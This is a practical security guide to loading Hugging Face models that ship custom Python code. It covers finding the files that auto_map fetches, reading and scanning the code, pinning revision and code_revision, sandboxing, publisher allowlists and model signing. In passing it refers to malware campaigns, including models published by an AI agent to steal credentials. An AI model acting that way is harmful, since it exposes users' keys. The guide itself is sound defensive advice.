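A user who can run a model only with its author's code should find every file the loader will import, read those files, pin their versions, and run them somewhere they can do little harm. No single step is enough, because a reader may overlook a malicious line, and pinning the version then keeps that line in place. Isolation limits what the line can reach but doesn't ensure that the model's answers are correct.

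Some models no longer need their custom code, so it is worth checking again before loading it. According to Nomic AI's *nomic-embed-text-v1.5*, the company's text-only embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for comparison, load without the trust flag from Transformers 5.5.0 onward. Jina AI's `jina-embeddings-v3` also has native support, but Hugging Face loads it from a separate repository, `jinaai/jina-embeddings-v3-hf`, so users have to change the name in their programs as well as upgrade. Both models used to depend on custom code in a second repository, which caused several of the problems described below.

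### Finding every file

Downloading a repository's files without loading the model runs none of the author's code. The user can then look for `auto_map` in the configuration and in the settings files for the tokenizer and for image or sound processing, which can have their own.

If an entry contains two hyphens in a row, the part before them is the name of another repository. sigridjineth, in *Update config.json*, proposed removing four such entries from a model's configuration. One of them was:

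```json
"AutoModel":
  "jinaai/xlm-roberta-flash-implementation--modeling_lora.XLMRobertaLoRA"
```

This entry makes the loader fetch `modeling_lora.py` from Jina AI's code repository, *xlm-roberta-flash-implementation*. The four entries name three files, but the repository contains others, such as `block.py`, and the loader also fetches any of these that the three files import. Ten people had contributed to the repository, in 59 commits, when the listing was made public.

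To find the full set, the user opens each named file, then opens every file it imports with a module name that starts with a dot, and repeats this until no new files appear. Imports without a dot refer to installed packages. The loader's error message doesn't list every missing package, because the check in Hugging Face's source code skips imports inside a `try` block, where authors often put optional packages.

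Even a careful list of files can be incomplete, because code can download more files while it runs. The user has to check for such downloads when reading the code.

### Reading the code

Ordinary model code is repetitive. It imports PyTorch and parts of Transformers, then defines a class that stores the settings and a class for each kind of layer. Each layer class has one function that creates the layer and another, usually called `forward`, that does the arithmetic. Tokenizer code also reads a vocabulary file from the model's folder. Outside these definitions, a file normally contains little except imports and a few constants. Any other top-level instruction deserves attention because it runs as soon as the loader imports the file.

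Some actions have little to do with arithmetic, and the user should be able to explain each one before loading the model.

| What the code does | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|
| Connects to the internet | Downloading weights or another part of the model |
| Starts another program | Compiling a kernel for the user's chip |
| Installs a package | Saving the user a step, though the user should do this by hand |
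| Reads files outside the model's folder | Looking for earlier downloads |
| Reads environment variables | Choosing a graphics processor |
| Opens a pickle file | Loading old weights |
| Runs text as code | Choosing a function by its name, for which safer methods exist |
| Decodes a long unreadable string | Storing a small table, though a separate data file would be clearer |

Legitimate code sometimes connects to the internet. In *Model failing in prod after today's config.yaml update*, philipkiely-baseten traced an error in a Nomic AI model to a line in the company's Python code that required a Hugging Face access token. A reviewer who had questioned that line beforehand would have found a harmless explanation and learned that the model might not load without network access.

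When someone republishes another author's code with a fine-tuned model, the quickest check is to compare the two sets of files with a diff tool. Often the files are identical, and the user has to judge only the original. A changed line that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning needs an explanation from the person who changed it. Comparing files also makes updates quicker to review, because the user can focus on what changed since the last version.

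Reading the code takes time and some skill. Jina AI's `block.py` alone is 17.8 kB, or several hundred lines of Python. A reader who doesn't know the architecture can still recognize a network connection, but may miss an unintentional bug that an attacker could exploit. Few people will also read the packages that the code imports, and compiled kernels are not practical to read.

Scanners can help with long files. Bandit and Semgrep, two of the tools in Siddiq and colleagues' survey, flag calls that start programs, run text as code or open pickle files. Most of Bandit's alerts came from its rule about assert statements, so the user can turn that rule off and review the rest. This is practical because serious alerts are rare. On OpenCSG, the most frequent high-severity alert was for starting a program through the system's command shell, and Siddiq and colleagues counted only 35 of these among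 about 19,000 alerts. On ModelScope, a similar rule produced 12 of about 21,000.

A scan that raises no alerts is much weaker evidence that code is safe than reading the code and having no questions left, because scanners can miss instructions that a program assembles only at run time. Scanners are best used to decide what to read first.

### Fixing the version

A review applies only to the version the reviewer read. Hugging Face therefore recommends loading a custom model from a specific commit hash, which always refers to the same files. The user can copy the hash from the repository's history and pass it to the loader as `revision`. This setting also accepts the name of a branch or tag, but the repository's owner can point either one to different files. The default is the `main` branch, which normally changes with every update.

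If the code is in a different repository from the weights, a separate setting, `code_revision`, selects the code's version. According to Hugging Face, this also defaults to `main`. A user who sets only `revision` therefore gets fixed weights but whatever code the other repository's owner published most recently.

Nomic AI, for example, kept the weights of its embedding models in one set of repositories and their shared Python code in a separate repository, `nomic-bert-2048`. A developer renamed a class in the shared code from `NomicBertConfig` to `ContextualNomicBertConfig`. Within an hour, jfroggatt-tech2r reported in *JXM Update ba22e9d Generates Error* that the model no longer loaded. Another user replied that the new file had downloaded automatically and broken a running application.

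The weights had not changed. In *the nomic embedding model fails with error*, lbwavebo-uber got the same error when loading an embedding model whose repository still referred to the old class name. Pinning that repository to a fixed revision would not have helped, because the class had been renamed in another repository. The developer soon reversed the rename.

Users noticed this accident because their programs crashed. If an attacker had taken over the shared repository and kept the class names, the models would still have loaded, and every program without a fixed code revision would have run the attacker's code. Unexplained changes to such files are also normal. On 18 November 2024, zpn (2024) added 2 lines to Nomic AI's shared code and removed 13 in *Update modeling_hf_nomic_bert.py*, gave no description, and merged the change the same day.

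For a model like this, the user's settings have the following effects.

| What the user fixes | Weights | Code in the second repository |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Newest | Newest |
| `revision` | Fixed | Newest |
| `revision` and `code_revision` | Fixed | Fixed, if both settings reach the loader |
| Local copies of both, with `auto_map` edited to match | Fixed | Fixed |

Revision settings don't always reach the loader. In the discussion *code_revision problem with ST*, a user of Sentence Transformers, a library for embedding models, passed a code revision for `jina-embeddings-v3` and found that the library removed it before the model's own code could use it. The user later closed the discussion because the setting was no longer necessary for that project. vLLM has separate revision settings for the model, its code and its tokenizer. According to Red Hat's list of these settings, the model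 and code settings each fall back to the default version if the user leaves them out.

After loading, the user can check which code the loader used by printing the full class names of the configuration, model and tokenizer. For custom code from the Hub, these names include the commit hash. For code in a local folder, the 2026 version of the loader instead uses the first 16 characters of a hash of the Python files, so the names change if anyone edits those files.

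A commit hash doesn't guarantee that a file will stay available. When the Nomic AI model failed in production, philipkiely-baseten tried to go back to an earlier revision, but someone had deleted code it needed. Another user in the thread found a more durable solution by copying the Python files into the model's local folder and removing the second repository's name from `auto_map`, so the loader no longer looked elsewhere for the code.

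Users who copy the files also need to edit `auto_map` to point to the local code. In the forum thread *Could not locate the configuration_hf_nomic_bert.py*, someone whose network blocked Hugging Face had downloaded both repositories by hand, but the loader could not find the code, most likely because the configuration still pointed to the repository on the Hub. A user in the thread gave up and switched to a different model.

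The user also needs to pin the versions of the packages the model's code depends on, because an update to one of them can change what the code does. Pinning does not make the chosen version safe. If the code was already malicious when the user copied the hash, the user will load the same malicious code every time.

### Isolating the code

Running the code in isolation can limit the damage from anything harmful that a person reviewing it missed. The usual tools are a container, which gives a program its own view of the files and network but shares the host's operating system, and a virtual machine, which runs a separate operating system. Either one helps only if the user keeps valuable things out of it.

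An example command in Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* shows how much an ordinary container can still reach. It passes the user's Hugging Face token into the container, gives it access to every graphics processor, leaves downloads on, and lets it write to a cache folder on the host. It also turns off label separation, an extra barrier between the container and the host's files. These settings are convenient for serving a model that the user trusts, and some models require a token to download, but the settings are a poor choice for running a stranger's code.

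| What the code can reach | Ordinary workstation | Red Hat's example container | Restricted container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything the user can open | The container's own files and the cache folder | The model's files, which it cannot change, and an empty working folder |
| Access keys | Any in the user's files or environment variables | The Hugging Face token | None |
| Outgoing network | Open | Open | Blocked |
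| Graphics processors | All | All | Only those the model needs |
| What remains afterwards | Anything the code wrote | Changes to the cache folder | Only the results that the user copies out |

To set up the restricted version, the user first downloads the model, its code and its packages on a machine with network access, without loading anything, and then copies them into the container. Transformers has an offline mode that loads only files already on disk. This prevents accidental downloads, but the model's code can still open its own connection, so the container must also block the network. A log of blocked connections can help identify suspicious code, because most models have no reason to attempt a connection once their files are in place.

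Advice for fixing a failed model can undo this work. Nomic AI suggested logging in to Hugging Face to fix the token error, and philipkiely-baseten did so from within the program. That got the model running again, but it also gave a token to a process that ran custom code. If a download needs a token, the user should use one that can only read the necessary repositories and remove it before loading the model.

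A cache folder shared by several containers is another weak point. The container in Red Hat's example is deleted when it stops, but any files that malicious code altered in the cache remain, and the next container can load them. Giving each untrusted model its own folder, or making the shared one read-only, prevents this.

Code can escape even a well-configured container, because all containers on a server share its operating system kernel and a flaw in the kernel can let code out. One version of the malware in the Qwen2 campaign could escape from a container. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because the code would have to take over the guest system and then find a flaw in the software that separates it from the host. For code that nobody has reviewed, a virtual machine on a server with no other important work is the better choice.

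Graphics processors weaken the separation further. Code in a container uses them through a driver in the host's operating system, and a flaw in that driver could let the code escape the container. If programs take turns on the same graphics processor, one might also be able to read data that another left in the processor's memory. The user can reserve a graphics processor for the untrusted model while it runs, or try a small model on the machine's main processor, which is slower but avoids the driver.

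Isolation can't protect the data that users give the model, because the model author's code handles every input and produces every answer. In a shared service, that code could put one customer's text into another customer's reply without opening an outgoing connection. It could also behave well in a short test and differently later, so even after a successful trial in a restricted container, the restrictions have to stay in production for as long as the custom code is used.

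### Publisher lists and reviewed versions

Organizations can't rely on every employee or customer to follow these steps, so some restrict whose code may run. Exoscale's *Trusted model providers* describes one such restriction. Exoscale, a European cloud company, runs Hugging Face models for its customers and allows custom code only from 19 approved accounts, including those of DeepSeek, Meta, Microsoft, Moonshot AI, NVIDIA and OpenAI. If a customer tries to turn on the flag for any other publisher's model, deployment stops with an error.

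Customers can ask Exoscale to add another publisher to the list by sending the model's address, their intended use, and any special packages it needs. Exoscale considers security, licensing and compatibility, and doesn't promise approval. Neither Nomic AI nor Jina AI is on the list, so unless Exoscale approved a customer's request, their models could run there only without custom code.

The rule would have stopped the Qwen2 imitations and the AI agent's credential-stealing models, which all came from unapproved accounts. Because the list contains exact account names, it also blocks accounts with names that plausibly imitate a company's. The list takes little work to maintain, since one decision covers all of a publisher's models.

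The main weakness of approving whole accounts is that the approval covers too much. It extends to everything an account publishes later, including anything an attacker uploads after taking it over. Some approved accounts also republish other people's work, as Unsloth does with its compressed copies of other companies' models. And a list that checks only who published the model may miss code that the model's configuration fetches from someone else's repository.

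An organization can instead approve particular versions of a model. It records the commit hashes of the weights and the code that someone has reviewed, along with the package versions, and allows only those to run. An attacker who later takes over the publisher's account can't affect a version that is already approved. But every update needs another review, and slow reviews can leave users with old code that has known flaws.

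For a company that uses a handful of custom-code models, approving specific versions is clearly better than approving publishers, and comparing each update with the last approved version keeps the work manageable. A cloud provider whose customers may choose among thousands of models can't easily review them all, so a list of approved publishers is a reasonable minimum. Its customers can still pin the versions of their own models if the service lets them. The two rules also work well together, so that reviewers check only models from approved publishers and only approved versions can run.

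### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a user check that files have not changed since a particular person or organization signed them. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains the method. A program computes a hash of every file in the model's repository and writes the hashes and file names into a list called a manifest, which the publisher signs. The user's program recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. If someone has changed one line of a Python file, its hash no longer matches and the check fails.

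The user also has to specify who should have signed the model, because an attacker can put a valid signature on a malicious model under another name. With the tool in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user gives the expected identity and the service that verifies it, such as the signer's login provider.

Signatures are most useful against tampering on a mirror or in a cache. They can also help after someone hijacks a publisher's account on the hub, if the attacker can't also sign as the publisher. They don't show that anyone has reviewed the code, and an honest publisher can sign code with a serious mistake in it.

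A signature on a model's repository covers only the files in that repository. If `auto_map` points to code in a second repository, the weights can pass the signature check even if that code has changed. Transformers doesn't check these signatures when it fetches custom code, so the user has to verify them separately before loading the model.

The main standard for signing models is Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. It works with any model format, and publishers can sign with Sigstore, their own certificates or an ordinary key pair. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the software on 4 April 2025. The written specification followed in June, and Maruseac (2025) thanked contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, among others.

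Adoption of model signing is uneven. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the standard, reports that Google's Kaggle is also adopting it. In October 2025, Sigstore's signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labeled "alpha", which normally means users should expect changes. In July 2026, OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) described work to extend signing to datasets and AI agent workflows.

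Users don't have to wait for publishers to adopt the standard. After reviewing a model, a company can put the weights and all the Python files in one folder, sign the folder, and check the signature before every load. This signature is more useful than the publisher's would be because it proves that the files are the ones the company's reviewer approved.

### What authors can do

Authors can save their users much of this work, most valuably by seeking native support. In the discussion *Ship modeling code without `einops` and open a PR to upstream modeling*, the maintainer of another open-source project asked Nomic AI to do this and to drop einops, a small package for rearranging tensors, because PyTorch's own operations could replace it. Nomic AI replied that it would welcome contributions, which annoyed the maintainer, who saw the work as the company's job. Nomic AI's models did eventually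 get native support.

Until then, authors should keep the code short, put it in the same repository as the weights, and leave out training scripts that users don't need. If several models must share code, each model's page should give the commit hash of the code that the author tested with it. Authors should list every package with its version and explain any network access. They should also describe each change to the code, and avoid renaming classes that published configurations refer to or deleting files that older versions need.

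An author whose code runs on thousands of machines also has to protect the account that publishes it. The author can use two-factor login and access tokens with limited permissions, and can require a second person to approve changes to Python files. Signing each release gives users a way to notice if an attacker gets into the account anyway.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer of someone else's deployment should ask for evidence, such as the printed class names or the command that started the container. The reviewer should assume that the code can change at any time unless someone can show that the versions are fixed, and that it can reach everything the user running it can reach unless someone can show how the model is isolated.

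- **Need:** Does the newest version of the library or inference engine still require the custom code?
- **Files:** Is there a list of every repository, Python file and package involved in loading the model?
- **Review:** Who read the code, at which commit, and how did they explain any network access, outside programs or unrelated files?
- **Versions:** Have the weights, code and tokenizer each been fixed to a commit hash, and do the printed class names show the expected hashes?
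- **Flag:** Is the trust flag on only for this model, or for any model whose name the program receives?
- **Updates:** Is the library itself current? Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) lists a security fix for the processing of chat templates in Transformers 5.22.2, which came out after 29 October 2026.
- **Isolation:** Does the model run without access keys, outgoing network access or unnecessary files, in production as well as in testing?
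- **Response:** Who approves a new version, and which passwords and keys would need replacing if the code turned out to be malicious?
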